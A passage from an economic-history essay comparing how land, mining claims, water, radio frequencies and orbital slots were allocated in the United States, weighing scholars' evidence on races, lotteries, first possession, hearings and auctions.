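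Oklahoma resembles a natural experiment because officials used three methods of distributing land there within 17 years, but they did not assign the methods at random. The land differed, and by 1906 the surrounding country had farms, railroads and courts. Fewer lawsuits after the lottery, for example, could be partly due to all of these differences.

### Was the hurry deliberate?

The economist Douglas Allen argues that the US government had a reason to want early settlement, which the theory treats as a loss. In his account, a territory full of settlers cost less to hold than an empty one that soldiers had to defend against rival claimants, above all the Native nations. Free land attracted people quickly, and the residence rule kept them there. The government accepted less valuable farming for a time because it then needed less military force.

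In the last section's main example, the race destroyed value worth 10.3 in today's money. If guarding the empty plot until the best date would have cost more than that, the government would have done better to let people race.

Earlier laws offer some support for Allen's account. In 1842 Congress offered 160 acres in Florida to each person willing to fight in the war there against Native resistance and to occupy and cultivate the land for five years. Between 1850 and 1853 it offered 320 acres to single men and 640 to couples who settled in Oregon. Bradsher notes that Congress made such offers where the nation wanted settlers. If the crowds in Oklahoma were smaller than reported, the cost of rushing people in was also smaller, which makes the bargain Allen describes more plausible.

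The timing of homesteading fits his argument less well. Migration to Dakota became large only after 1868, by which time the government had driven the Sioux onto a reservation west of the Missouri. Settlers moved into southwestern Kansas after the Red River War of 1875 had cleared the tribes from the area. In both cases the army went first, though settlers may still have made it cheaper to hold the land afterwards. Claimants also received more homestead patents after 1900, when the United States faced little armed resistance in the West, than before.

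Oklahoma is particularly hard to reconcile with Allen's argument. The United States had already obtained the Creek and Seminole land in 1889, and soldiers were there to keep settlers out. The boomers had helped force the sale, but the race at noon on April 22 did not make the government's hold on the district more secure.

Politicians' stated motives were mixed too. Eastern labor reformers wanted free land as a way out of low wages and bad working conditions, and Lincoln spoke of giving every man the means of "benefiting his condition". Such statements don't rule out a strategic purpose, but they make it hard to treat the saving on defence as the main reason for the law.

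Allen's argument also concerns the cost to the government. The government saved money by using settlers, partly at the expense of the people those settlers displaced. Some tribes later won payments or recovered land, but the government didn't count those sums at the time. If the tribes' losses count, homesteading may have been a cheap way for the government to take territory but not an efficient use of the land.

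### Plots too small for the plains

Libecap (2006), in *The Assignment of Property Rights on the Western Frontier*, describes the homestead system as combining first possession with uniform allocation, since the first person to file got the land but everyone got a plot of the same size. He finds that the uniform plot size did more harm than the race for land.

A farm of 160 acres suited the Midwest, where at least 30 inches of rain fell in a typical year. West of the 98th meridian, which runs from North Dakota down through Texas, farmers could expect 20 inches or much less. Many of them believed that rain would increase once they ploughed the land, so they didn't press for bigger plots. In 1878 the explorer John Wesley Powell recommended pasture homesteads of 2,560 acres, but Congress never adopted his proposal. It raised the limit on homesteads to 320 acres in many dry areas in 1909 and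 to 640 acres for grazing land in 1916.

Libecap and Zeynep Hansen studied the drought that reached eastern Montana in 1917. They estimate that a typical homestead's net income fell from $2,225 a year to a loss of $114. They also used local directories to track more than 7,000 farms in three counties from 1916 to 1930. The number of farms fell by 43 percent and the average size doubled. In two of the counties, an average-sized farm had a two-in-three chance of failing during the drought. Larger farms survived more often because their owners could leave some land unplanted to store moisture or could raise livestock as well as wheat.

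On the Great Plains, neighbours took more than 60 years to buy and combine plots that were too small. Coase's argument about costless trade suggests this would have happened quickly, but homesteaders had few other jobs to go to, and many sold only when they retired or died.

Evidence from Georgia supports the same conclusion. Early in the nineteenth century, the state used lotteries to distribute land taken from the Creek and Cherokee, in plots whose size varied by area. The economists Hoyt Bleakley and Joseph Ferrie compared farms in these areas and found that their sizes reflected the original plots for decades. This comparison is better evidence on this point than the Montana directories because officials had drawn Georgia's plot lines before the farmers arrived, whereas drought and falling prices also pushed farmers out in Montana.

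Small plots also made it harder to control erosion. A farmer could slow the wind by leaving strips of land unplanted, but this took a third to a half of his farm out of production, and much of the benefit went to neighbours downwind. Someone with 160 acres could rarely afford to lose that income. Protecting an area properly required such measures across 50,000 to 500,000 acres, so hundreds of small owners had to agree. Few took part, and in the 1930s the exposed soil blew away in the Dust Bowl storms.

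Hansen and Libecap tested this explanation with census data from 285 Great Plains counties between 1930 and 1964. Over that period the average farm grew by 74 percent, and the share of cropland that farmers left unplanted rose almost fourfold. Counties that cultivated more of their farmland in the 1930s had worse erosion, even after Hansen and Libecap allowed for natural conditions. They estimated that a county that cultivated all of its farmland was more than twice as likely to suffer severe wind erosion as one that cultivated the average share.

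They also point out that the droughts of the 1950s and 1970s did not bring back erosion on that scale. This is weaker evidence, because by then farmers also had federal soil conservation programs and better equipment. Comparing counties in the same decade avoids that problem, although farmers in counties with small plots may have differed in other ways, such as how much they owed.

Homesteading caused a different problem for ranchers, who had reached much of the dry range first. They needed more than 10,000 acres each to run cattle at an efficient scale, far more than the law allowed them to claim. They therefore divided the range informally by first possession, enforced the boundaries through livestock associations and fenced 9 to 11 million acres. The law refused to recognize this division, so the General Land Office removed the fences and homesteaders filed claims in the middle of the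 ranches. Ranchers then let their cattle eat the grass down to the ground to discourage newcomers. This made the range less valuable, and Libecap reports more cattle deaths, fewer calves and lower weights as a result.

### Comparing homesteaded places with others

The lasting effect of the Homestead Act is hard to measure by comparing counties full of homesteads with counties where settlers bought their land, because railroads and speculators had often taken the better sites. A homesteaded county may be poorer today because its soil was worse or its farms were farther from a station. Mattheis and Raz, in *There's No Such Thing As Free Land*, point out that despite the act's enormous scale, evidence of its causal effect on development is limited.

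One of the two approaches relies on where the frontier was in 1862. Before that year settlers could buy unlimited amounts of public land, and afterwards they could also claim 160 acres for free. Places on either side of the frontier may therefore have had similar land but different chances of being homesteaded. The comparison is convincing only if nothing else changed sharply at the same line, which is a strong assumption during a civil war and a railroad boom.

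Even then, the comparison would measure the combined effect of the whole homestead system. Free land came with a race to file, a limit of 160 acres and five years of required residence, so a difference between two counties could come from any of these. The Georgia study gives better evidence on plot size because the state varied it while using lotteries throughout. But because the lotteries involved no race, the study cannot show how much value people would have lost in one.

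## Mining camp codes: rules that claimants wrote themselves

In Oklahoma the government set the rules for claiming land before the race began. The miners who went to California from 1848 onward found gold on federal land that had no such rules, so they wrote their own.

### A gap in the law

James Marshall found gold on January 24, 1848, at a sawmill he was building for the landowner John Sutter. Nine days later the United States and Mexico signed the treaty that transferred California. Under Mexican law, a person could acquire a mine by applying to a local official, and then had to keep working it. On February 12 the American military governor, Colonel Richard Mason, abolished that procedure without replacing it. Clay and Wright (2012), in *Gold Rush Legacy*, think he had not yet heard of the find and wanted to protect landowners from people who might claim the minerals under their property.

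Congress did not pass a law allowing private claims to minerals on California's public land until 1866, and until then the miners were technically trespassers. It had earlier leased lead mines in the Midwest, but had dismantled that system by 1848 because so many people evaded the 10 percent royalty.

Mason could not have removed the miners. Umbeck (1977) reports in *The California Gold Rush* that soldiers earned $7 a month and that many deserted to dig for gold. Mason estimated that 4,000 miners were at work in July 1848. Clay and Wright conservatively estimate that 101,000 people arrived overland between 1848 and 1850, and another 75,000 by sea in 1849 and 1850.

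Sutter had the earliest claim to the ground around the mill, based on an agreement with the local Native people, and he charged miners up to half of what they found. He later reduced his share to a third, then stopped collecting in the summer of 1848 after a party from Oregon refused to pay.

### From a hole in the ground to a written code

At first, a miner often had no exclusive right even to the spot where he was digging. In October 1848 Walter Colton saw a man strike gold in a hole he had dug for a tent pole, and some forty people with picks were soon digging around him. *Gold Rushes Are All the Same* (McDowell 2012) describes a custom that emerged that year, which let a miner keep a hole as long as he was working it. He left his tools there to show that he was coming back.

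As the camps filled, miners began to hold meetings. One man recalled a camp where 15 or 20 people had each picked a spot without trouble. After about a week, two of them dug close enough together to quarrel over the size of their claims. Friends of one of them called an evening meeting. By then the camp had at least 50 people. The meeting elected a chairman, marked out a mining district of about three miles by two, and set a maximum claim size. The rules of such meetings applied to everyone who mined in the district, including later arrivals.

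Umbeck reproduces the code of Jackass Gulch as a typical example. Each person could hold one claim by occupying it, and the claim "must not exceed one hundred feet square". He could buy others if two disinterested people certified the bill of sale. While there was too little water to wash the dirt, he had to renew his posted notice every ten days. Once there was enough, he lost the claim after five days' absence, "except in case of sickness, accident or reasonable excuse". A jury of five settled disputes.

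Clay and Wright counted the provisions in 52 codes from 1850 to 1852:

| Provision | Number of codes |
|---|---|
| Claim size | 52 |
| Number of claims a person could hold by occupation | 47 |
| Work requirement | 42 |
| An official recorder | 42 |
| Permission to sell or transfer | 36 |
| Duty to record the claim | 33 |
| Marking of the claim | 30 |
| Procedure for disputes | 24 |
| Bonus for discovery | 10 |
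| Restrictions on foreign miners | 8 |
| Definition of abandonment | 4 |

The rules varied between camps. Kanazawa's *The Extralegal Origins of First Possession* draws on 128 codes from 1850 to 1867. Springfield required a miner to work at least one day in three during the season. Jamestown gave him three days to dig a ditch one foot wide and one foot deep on his claim.

### Did the codes make claims secure?

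Umbeck regards the codes as contracts. In 1848 a miner on crowded ground could move upstream, but in 1849 good ground became scarce, and exclusive rights were now worth the trouble of negotiating and enforcing.

In a 1981 book, which McDowell summarizes, Umbeck added an explanation of claim sizes. A miner can spend his time digging or fighting his neighbours for more ground. Suppose another ten feet would yield $50 in gold, but taking and holding it would cost him four days of digging worth $16 a day. Fighting would lose him $14, so he leaves his neighbour alone. Miners could therefore agree in advance on the sizes that fighting would have produced. In this account, the work requirement kept enough men in the camp to defend one another's claims.

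Umbeck collected nearly 200 codes and found that miners had adopted every one by majority vote. He reasons that if miners were about equally skilled with guns, the larger side would have won a fight anyway. He also argues that miners behaved as if their claims were secure, since they paid thousands of dollars for rich ones and built ditches that might earn nothing for months. When Congress offered them full title in 1866, few accepted. By 1867 the government had issued only four patents, and California's gold output had barely changed.

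Clay and Wright (2004), in *Order Without Law?*, argue instead that the codes dealt as much with the rights of claim jumpers, who took over claims they considered abandoned, as with those of holders. Miners were racing to find a few rich deposits. Most claims turned out to be poor, so a miner usually dug just long enough to find that out and then moved on. Men without claims could vote at the meetings, and they had no reason to let the first arrivals keep the whole district. In the 1851 code of Poverty Hill, Yorktown and Chili Camp, seven of the nine articles limit what a holder could have or state what he had to do to keep it. Clay and Wright consider jumping the most common way to acquire a claim.

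Some of the evidence fits both accounts. Umbeck's critics object that Americans hardly ever fought one another over claims, but his theory also predicts peace, because people agree on rules to avoid fighting. Claims grew from 10 or 15 feet on a side in the first codes to as much as 100 yards by 1857. Umbeck's theory can explain this growth because poorer ground is less worth fighting for, but one of Kanazawa's reasons also fits: a miner needs more poor ground to make a living. McDowell's objection is harder to answer. A man who attacks an armed neighbour risks his life, and Umbeck's theory provides no way to compare that risk with the value of time spent mining.

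The way miners lost claims separates the two accounts better. Umbeck describes a river bar where men without claims outnumbered the holders, voted to cut claims to forty feet, and had everyone choose again in order of arrival. He treats this as the power of the majority and found no other case of outsiders outnumbering a whole district. But for the holders, the vote meant that a claim was safe only until the next meeting. Routine claim jumping and constant lawsuits also support Clay and Wright's account.

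The high prices and heavy investment support Umbeck, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary claims. A buyer might pay a great deal for a few weeks of mining very rich ground. Many of the most expensive projects, such as diverting a river from its bed, belonged to companies, and McDowell notes that these led to a great deal of litigation. In another paper, *Efficiency and/or Fairness?*, Kanazawa takes a middle position, arguing that miners used the codes to try to keep mining open to many people but also responded to the advantages of larger operations.

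The disagreement affects how wasteful the rush looks. A secure claim ends the race for that piece of ground. If others can jump the claim, its holder has to keep digging or lose it, and newcomers keep arriving to look for openings. McDowell writes that most miners lost money even at the height of the rush, which suggests that the codes preserved little of the rent for the average miner.

McDowell also doubts that American ideas of fairness produced the system, because similar rules appeared among miners who knew nothing of California. In the Brazilian rush of the 1980s, miners without machinery held claims about five metres square and could lose any they left unworked. In Benin in the 1990s, a miner had a right to a shaft only while he was mining there. McDowell attributes the pattern to geology, since gold near the surface attracts more people with simple tools than anyone can keep out.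 These cases show that such rules can arise without American culture, but scholars have studied too few of the past century's rushes to show that they always do.

### What the written codes leave out

Many camps in 1849 never wrote down their rules, and fires destroyed most of the codes that were written. Clay and Wright's full collection covers 147 districts between 1849 and 1880, about 30 percent of the total. According to McDowell, two thirds of the codes in Umbeck's 1981 analysis date from after the rush proper, which she ends in 1852. The dates can also be uncertain. Umbeck uses Jackass Gulch as an example of the codes miners were writing by the end of 1849, but Kanazawa dates its code to 1852.

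A written rule is also poor evidence that people obeyed it. McDowell finds that miners largely ignored the duty to record claims. They got around the limit of one claim by registering extra claims for invented partners or buying a second in a hired man's name. Few codes defined abandonment, so the texts often don't show when neighbours would treat an absent man's claim as free. They also can't show how often claim jumping took place or how often it ended peacefully, so historians depend on diaries, newspapers and court cases, which probably overrepresent dramatic disputes.

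### Who could not claim

Native Californians were among the first to mine the gold, many of them working for Sutter and other settlers. Some early traders cheated them with an extra-heavy weight known as the "digger ounce", after an insulting name for the local people. By the autumn of 1848 competition for their labour had raised their pay to the equivalent of $20 a day, about what white miners earned. American miners later drove Native Californians, Spanish speakers and Chinese miners from the diggings, and individual Americans stole claims from members of all three groups.

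In April 1850 the state legislature added a tax on foreign miners of $20 a month, nearly three times a soldier's pay. Those who did not pay could be evicted. Merchants and newspaper editors objected, and the legislature repealed the tax the next year. In 1852 it introduced a new tax of $3 a month.

Only eight of the 52 codes that Clay and Wright studied restricted foreigners, so most of this exclusion doesn't appear in the codes. The exclusion is also the clearest support for Umbeck's view that rights depended on force, because Americans voted on how to divide the ground among themselves but used violence to keep other groups off it. Yet lawyers of the time traced the codes' main principles, that discovery gives title and continued work preserves it, to Spanish and Mexican mining law.

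### The Comstock Lode and the federal acts

In 1851 California told its courts to decide mining cases by the customs of the camp, as long as these did not conflict with state law or the constitution. Judges could now enforce rules that the miners, who were trespassers, had made for themselves.

Miners took the rules to Nevada, where in January 1859 they found the Comstock Lode, a large body of silver and gold ore. *Government Support of Private Claims to Public Minerals* (Libecap 1979) reports that about a hundred prospectors there had relied on spoken agreements before the find. The find raised a miner's yield from $5 to $100 a day and brought in thousands of people, who organized three districts with written codes.

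Here the ore ran deep underground, and nobody could tell from the surface where it went. The Gold Hill code therefore gave each claimant 300 feet along the vein and let him follow that section wherever it led, even beneath someone else's claim. This right, which lawyers call an extralateral right, protected a miner who had paid for a long tunnel, but it also made boundaries hard to establish. Miners often preferred to keep boundaries vague until they knew where the ore was. When the Union and Princess Company struck ore, the neighbouring Yellow Jacket company enlarged its own claim to cover the find.

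The miners' courts could not keep up with the disputes. By late 1860 much of the shallow ore was gone, and investors, mainly from San Francisco, were buying the leading mines. A part-time recorder and a jury of neighbours had been enough for a hole that a man might abandon within days, but not for deep mines with distant shareholders. Congress made Nevada a territory in 1861, but its three judges had to hear both trials and appeals. By August 1864 annual output had grown from $257,000 in 1859 to $16 million, and more than 300 cases were waiting, most about mines.

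The federal act of 1866 opened mineral land to citizens and to people who had declared their intent to become citizens. Claimants had to follow local rules when filing. If nobody objected within 90 days, a claimant could buy the land for $5 an acre plus the cost of a survey. Each claimant could have 200 feet along a vein, and its discoverer could have 200 more. Libecap traces this act and the act of 1872 to Comstock law, and notes that both acts still governed rights to metals on public land when he wrote.

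These laws also ended hopes that mining on public land would become a major source of federal revenue. Clay and Wright argue that open prospecting had a benefit that simple models of a race leave out. Gold seekers stumbled on silver and later copper, and their experience helped make the United States the world's leading mining country. This was a real gain, but the history can't show whether the country would have done worse with well-enforced leases. Clay and Wright also point to persistent lawsuits and environmental damage, and they warn against drawing specific policy lessons.

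### First in time, first in right to water

Many gold deposits were on hills far from streams. By 1859 California had 5,726 miles of ditches and canals, built largely to bring water to the mines. Under the older riparian rule, everyone who owned land along a stream could make reasonable use of its water. Some camp codes instead gave the right to use water to whoever claimed it first, a rule now called prior appropriation.

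Kanazawa explains the choice by how much water returned to the stream. Suppose a stream carries 100 units and a miner diverts 20. If he works on the bank and 18 flow back, people downstream still have 98. If he carries the water to a dry hill and only 2 flow back, they have 82. When miners work on the bank, users hardly affect one another, so there is little reason to rank their claims. But someone who pays for a ditch to a dry hill needs to know that a newcomer can't take the water that fills it.

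Only 15 of the codes dealt with how people acquired water rights or whether they could take water out of the district. All four districts with only dry diggings, away from the streams, used the first-in-time rule, and none of the three with only wet diggings did. Three of the eight mixed districts used it, although Kanazawa's paper is inconsistent about one of the other five. The pattern fits his explanation, but the sample is small. He leaves open whether the camps' rules were the reason western courts later adopted prior appropriation.

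Leonard and Libecap give more weight to irrigation, because farmers in dry country had to bring water from distant streams. They assemble data on about 7,800 water rights in eastern Colorado from 1852 to 2013 in a preliminary 2015 draft. Under Colorado's rule, a claimant had to establish only how much water he was diverting, not how much the river held.

Prior appropriation spread over about 1.2 million square miles within 20 years. Leonard and Libecap take this speed as a sign that it brought large gains. But settlers were already claiming land and minerals by first possession and could easily copy the method, so the speed alone is weaker evidence than it seems.

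Settlers could see a stream's current flow but not how far it would fall in a drought, so they claimed too much water and built too many ditches. This is an important exception to Leonard and Libecap's argument that a rush for water need not waste rent. Suppose three farmers hold rights to 50, 30 and 20 units, in that order, on a stream that carried 100 units when they arrived. If a drought cuts the flow to 50, the first farmer takes all of it, and the other two have paid for ditches that stay dry.

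## Radio frequencies: one resource under four methods of allocation

A radio frequency is like a western stream in that one user can spoil it for another. A station sends out a wave that repeats a fixed number of times a second, which is its frequency, and a listener picks out the station by tuning a receiver to that frequency. If two nearby stations use the same frequency, the receiver can't separate them, so the listener hears both programmes at once. Broadcasting doesn't use up the frequency, but the frequency may be useless to both stations while they both transmit, so the right to keep others off it is valuable.

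A 1929 federal court ruling, reprinted by vLex, described the limits of radio technology. Stations had to be at least 10 kilocycles (10,000 cycles a second) apart, which left room for 96 channels between 550 and 1,500 kilocycles. Distant stations could share a channel, but each had a "nuisance area" in which it disturbed others on the same wavelength. A signal too weak for enjoyable listening can still ruin reception of another, and at night radio waves at these frequencies reflect off the upper atmosphere and travel hundreds of miles.

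### First use in the 1920s

The Radio Act of 1912 required anyone transmitting across state lines to have a licence from the Secretary of Commerce. Congress wrote the Act mainly for ships and telegraphy, but when broadcasting began around 1920, the Commerce Department applied it to the new stations. According to Hazlett (1998), in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*, the department protected whoever was already using a wavelength. Newcomers often bought an existing station. Licences lasted only 90 days, but a department lawyer told senators that they "ran to the station", so a buyer could normally expect to keep the wavelength.

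The department had little legal power to do this. The Intercity Radio Company had sent wireless telegrams from New York since January 1920, and when its last licence expired in November 1921, Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, refused to issue another. The company sued, and Judge Van Orsdel (1923) gave the appeal court's decision in *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co. Inc*. According to Bethel University's *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co., Inc*, the court ruled that Congress wanted the Secretary to minimize interference, not prevent it, so Hoover had to find the company a wavelength.

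The second case concerned the Zenith Radio Corporation, whose licence allowed it to broadcast only on Thursdays from 10 p.m. to midnight, and only if General Electric's Denver station didn't want the time. In December 1925 Zenith broadcast at other times and on a different wavelength, and the government prosecuted. Judge Wilkerson (1926), in *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation*, found for the company. He wrote that Congress had withheld from the Secretary of Commerce "the power to prescribe additional regulations". He also asked what standard the Secretary was supposed to use if the act did let him divide hours between two companies.

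The Justice Department came to the same conclusion, according to the Federal Judicial Center, and in July 1926 Hoover announced that he would stop enforcing the assignments. Stations could then choose their own wavelength, power and hours. Almost 200 new stations opened over the next seven months, by the Supreme Court's later count, and existing stations moved to better channels.

Some established broadcasters went to court. In September 1926, according to Quimbee's *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station, Inc*, a rival moved to within 50 kilocycles of WGN, the Chicago Tribune's station. The Tribune argued that it had long used its wavelength, had spent heavily on the station, and was associated with the wavelength by the public. An Illinois judge recognized its priority and ordered the rival to stay at least 50 kilocycles away. Radio Broadcast's *The Courts Aid in the Radio Tangle*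 (1927) treated this as the first ruling of its kind, although it came from a court of limited jurisdiction. It also reported that other suits were following.

Congress had confirmed the gold miners' customs in 1866, but it rejected the broadcasters' claims. A resolution of December 1926 required every licence applicant to waive any claim against the United States to a wavelength. The Radio Act of February 1927 set up a Federal Radio Commission to issue licences for up to three years where this served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity".

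### Did Congress end the chaos or a working system?

The usual defence of the 1927 act, which the Supreme Court accepted in 1943, is that the spectrum was too small for everyone who wanted to use it, so radio needed a regulator as much as cars needed traffic control. Coase replied in a 1959 article that almost every resource is scarce. People can't grow wheat and park cars on the same field, and the usual solution is to let someone own the field. He thought Congress had never seriously considered letting people own frequencies.

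Hazlett agrees with Coase about the remedy but not about the history. He argues that priority rules worked from 1920 to 1926, that the chaos began when Hoover stopped enforcing them, and that Congress knowingly cut off the courts' attempt to restore them. Established broadcasters wanted protection from newcomers, who could otherwise have claimed any vacant frequency, and politicians wanted influence over a new medium. A free licence, renewable under a vague standard, suited both.

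The record supports much of the sequence. Senator Clarence Dill, who wrote the 1927 act, said that Congress had meant from the beginning to prevent private ownership of wavelengths. The waiver would also have been pointless unless lawmakers expected stations to claim ownership. Coase was therefore wrong to think that nobody had considered private ownership.

It is harder to show that Hoover caused the disorder on purpose. A Hoover Institution review of Hazlett's account quotes Hoover's memoirs, where he complained that the "very success of the voluntary system" made it hard to get legislation. The complaint shows that he wanted a law and suggests that the old system had worked. But the government had lost two cases and its own lawyers had told him that he lacked the power, which was reason enough to stop. He had also been less favourable to the old system in the early 1920s, when he called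 the situation "simply intolerable" in *The Urgent Need for Radio Legislation*. He wanted Congress to release the wavelengths from 600 to 1,600 metres, which the 1912 act had reserved for the government, so the government had caused some of the scarcity itself.

One injunction also can't show that courts could have organized the whole band. The Chicago area had more than forty stations, but the band had room for only 20 channels spaced 50 kilocycles apart. If every station had won the same protection as WGN, only 20 could have broadcast at once. The rest would have had to share hours, sell out or persuade a judge to accept a smaller gap. An Illinois court would also have had trouble silencing a distant station in another state. In *Dispelling Revisionist Myths Regarding Spectrum Property Rights in the 1920s*, Jackson (2023) calls it a myth that property rights would have worked better than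 the 1927 act, partly because the frequencies then in use carry very differently from most of those in use today.

Historians also disagree about why Congress acted. Moss and Fein (2003), in *Radio Regulation Revisited*, argue that lawmakers mainly feared that a few owners would control political speech. Representative Luther Johnson of Texas said in 1926 that if a trust bought every newspaper, someone could start another, but if it bought the limited number of stations, the public would be helpless. Moss and Fein also point out that the act barred foreigners from holding licences, which is hard to explain as a favour to the existing owners because it reduced the number of people who could buy their stations.

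Speeches are weak evidence of motive, since a politician serving the broadcasters would also have talked about the public good. Moss and Fein accept that private interests may have played some part. Hazlett (2014), in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*, adds that Congress re-enacted the whole 1927 act in 1934, after seeing seven years of its results. This suggests Congress was content with the results, but public-spirited lawmakers could have been content too. There is good evidence that courts had begun to recognize priority and that Congress deliberately stopped them. No one knows whether priority would have produced an orderly market, because Congress acted only months after the first ruling.

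### Hearings, and the case for selling instead

The Federal Radio Commission, from 1927, and its successor, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), from 1934, held comparative hearings. Rival applicants argued that they would serve the public interest best, and the winner paid nothing for the licence. Applicants still competed for the economic rent, the extra profit from holding a scarce licence, but they did so through lawyers, engineers and political connections. The economist Harvey Levin estimated that this rent made up about 80 percent of the profits of VHF television stations. A winner could later sell the station and keep the value of the licence.

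The magazine Reason (2024) blames this system for delaying cellular telephones until the 1980s, though engineers had designed them during the Second World War. Hazlett attributes more than a decade of the delay to a bottleneck at the FCC. But the FCC decides both what people may use a frequency for and who gets the licence. Much of the cellular delay came from the first decision, so choosing licence holders faster would not have prevented that part of it.

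Leo Herzel, then a student, proposed in 1951 that the government auction licences. Coase developed the case in 1959, arguing that the government should define exclusive rights to frequencies and sell them. Dallas Smythe, a former chief economist of the FCC, dismissed Herzel's idea as something with which economists "amuse themselves". Opponents expected a market to bring back the chaos of 1926. But stations had been sold since the 1920s without causing interference, because the licence terms stayed the same under the new owner.

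Broadcasters promised to serve their communities in return for a free licence, and other critics feared that a buyer at auction would owe the public nothing. Economists answered that the government could write those duties into the licences it sold, or spend the proceeds on worthwhile programmes. Hazlett sees a legal difficulty with written duties. The courts let the government influence what stations broadcast partly because it gave the licences away, and direct orders about content would probably violate the First Amendment. He thinks this explains why politicians kept hearings but doesn't justify keeping them.

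Congressman John Dingell objected that those with the most money would win. Moss and Fein similarly argue that letting people buy and sell votes would give them to whoever valued them most, but few would call the result fair. This objection has more force for a television network than for a telephone company. Werbach (2003), in *Supercommons*, describes a more recent movement for a "spectrum commons", whose supporters think new technology has weakened the case for giving anyone exclusive rights. The FCC took a small step toward this in 1994, when it left 20 of the 140 megahertz in a new mobile band open to unlicensed devices such as wireless office networks.

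### The cellular lotteries

By 1981 the FCC had to license two cellular operators in each of 734 local markets, and it told Congress that so many hearings would be unmanageable. It asked for permission to hold auctions, but Congress authorized lotteries. According to Hazlett, broadcasters and their allies found lotteries less threatening. An auction would have implied that a licence's value belonged to the Treasury, and Congress might then have asked television stations to pay as well.

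The FCC used hearings for the first 30 markets, between 1982 and 1984, and drew lots for the other 1,408 licences between 1984 and 1989. Each citizen could apply once per market and had to show that they had the money and technical ability to build a telephone network. Firms known as application mills prepared the engineering plans and financial papers for thousands of would-be telephone companies. The FCC received nearly 400,000 applications, about 280 for each licence.

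Hazlett and Robert Michaels estimated that applicants wasted between $500 million and $1 billion, or very roughly $1,250 to $2,500 per application. Entry costs used up the whole prize in the earlier example of a land lottery, but they seem to have used up much less of the prize in the cellular lotteries. Applicants spent about $360,000 to $710,000 for every licence on offer, while by 1990 even the rural licences were worth an estimated $12 million on average. Some of that value appeared only after the draws, because resale prices rose unexpectedly and almost continuously from 1985 to 1990. But Hazlett estimates that the Treasury gave up several times as much revenue as applicants wasted, which would mean that most of the rent went to the lottery winners.

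Many winners soon sold their licences to established companies for millions of dollars. By 1990 the licences for metropolitan areas had a total market value of about $80 billion. The resales got the frequencies to firms that could use them, as expected from Coase's argument about trade, but the trading was expensive. The FCC noted in 1992 that companies trying to assemble national networks had probably spent more than $1 billion on brokers' fees alone. This was at least as much as the estimated waste on applications. The division into 734 markets was mostly to blame, since other countries commonly licensed national networks from the start.

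### Auctions since 1994

Congress authorized auctions in 1993, when the Clinton administration wanted the revenue to reduce the deficit. The first auction, held from July 25 to 29, 1994, offered ten national licences for services such as paging and drew winning bids of $617 million after 47 rounds. The next large sale took 14 weeks and brought bids of $7.02 billion for 99 regional mobile telephone licences. The winning bids in the 15 sales that Hazlett lists up to March 1998 total about $22.8 billion.

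The government did not collect all the money bid in its spectrum auctions. Congress had told the FCC to make sure that small businesses, rural telephone companies and firms owned by women or minorities won some licences. In the C block auction, which ended in May 1996, small firms could pay on favourable credit terms. Their bids totalled $9.27 billion after the FCC subtracted early defaults. Some of the winners then declared bankruptcy, and the FCC relaxed the payment schedules to prevent more defaults. Easy credit encourages high bids because a bidder can default if the licence turns out to be worth less than the debt.

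| Method | Time to assign licences | Known costs | Government revenue from licence sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use, 1920–27 | Little, if a channel was free | Buying out earlier stations; interference and lawsuits from 1926 | None |
| Hearings, from 1927 | About two years for 60 cellular licences | Legal fees and lobbying; no reliable total | None |
| Lotteries, 1984–94 | About five years for 1,408 cellular licences | $500 million to $1 billion for cellular applications | None |
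| Auctions, from 1994 | Two days to five months of bidding per sale | Preparing bids; defaults and bankruptcies | $22.8 billion in winning bids by March 1998 |

The 1993 law exempted over-the-air radio and television from auctions, and Congress extended auctions to new commercial stations only in 1997. Before that, the FCC planned to give existing television stations about 1,500 extra licences for digital broadcasts. Estimates of their value ranged from $12.5 billion to $70 billion. Proposals to auction them failed by 64 votes to 25 in the Senate and 408 to 16 in the House. The stations received new frequencies because they already held old ones, much as fishing boats received quotas for their past catch. In the incentive auction of 2016–17, the government paid some stations to give up frequencies.

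The FCC can hold auctions only while Congress allows it to. Its general authority expired in March 2023, and the One Big Beautiful Bill Act restored it in July 2025, through September 2034. The act requires the FCC to auction at least 800 megahertz, more than 800 times the width of the band that broadcasters fought over in 1926. At least 100 megahertz of this must come from the band between 3.98 and 4.2 gigahertz and be auctioned by July 2027.

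### What a before-and-after comparison can show

The United States has allocated radio frequencies by more methods than it used in the Oklahoma land openings, mostly under one agency. The government gave licences away until 1994 and then sold many of them, which provides fairly direct evidence about who received the rent. Lotteries attracted many applicants who had no plans to run a telephone company. Auctions discourage such applicants because the winner has to pay what the licence is worth.

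It is much harder to say how much auctions improved service. Hazlett, Muñoz and Avanzini (2011), in *What Really Matters in Spectrum Allocation Design*, argue that consumers gain far more from the retail market for wireless services than from licence revenue. That market depends on how many frequencies the government releases, how soon, and what uses it allows. All of these changed along with the method of assignment. Hearings mostly covered broadcasting and lotteries mostly cellular telephones, while the early auctions covered a later generation of mobile services.

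The terms of licences changed too. In 1993, the Cato Institute explained that a television licence allowed only television, so its holder could not switch to cellular service. A UHF television licence in Los Angeles then sold for less than $6 million per megahertz, while cellular licences sold for $70 million to $160 million. Auctioning the television licence would not have closed that gap, because the buyer would still have had to broadcast television. Later rules gave many licence holders more freedom, so anyone who simply compares the years before and after 1994 could mistake the benefits of that freedom for benefits of auctions.

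The first cellular licences allow a closer comparison, because the FCC assigned the same kind of licence by hearing and then by lottery within a few years. But it held the hearings for the largest cities, where licences were worth more and applicants had more reason to contest them, so the markets differed as well as the method.

Revenue varied enormously even among auctions. The C block covered 30 megahertz across the country and drew bids of $9.27 billion. Another 30 megahertz of mobile telephone licences brought $2.5 billion in January 1997. That April, a third sale of 30 megahertz, for a different class of wireless service, brought $13.6 million.

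## Orbital slots: what the filing registers show

A government can auction a frequency only for use within its own territory, but a satellite's signal can cover a third of the globe. Governments therefore settle claims to transmit from orbit through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency with 194 member states. The ITU holds no auctions, and claimants gain priority mainly by filing early. The filings now cover roughly a hundred times as many satellites as operate in orbit.

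### The ring above the equator

A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator circles the Earth in the time the Earth takes to turn once, so it stays above the same spot and a household dish pointed at it never has to move. Only one ring around the planet, the geostationary orbit, has this property.

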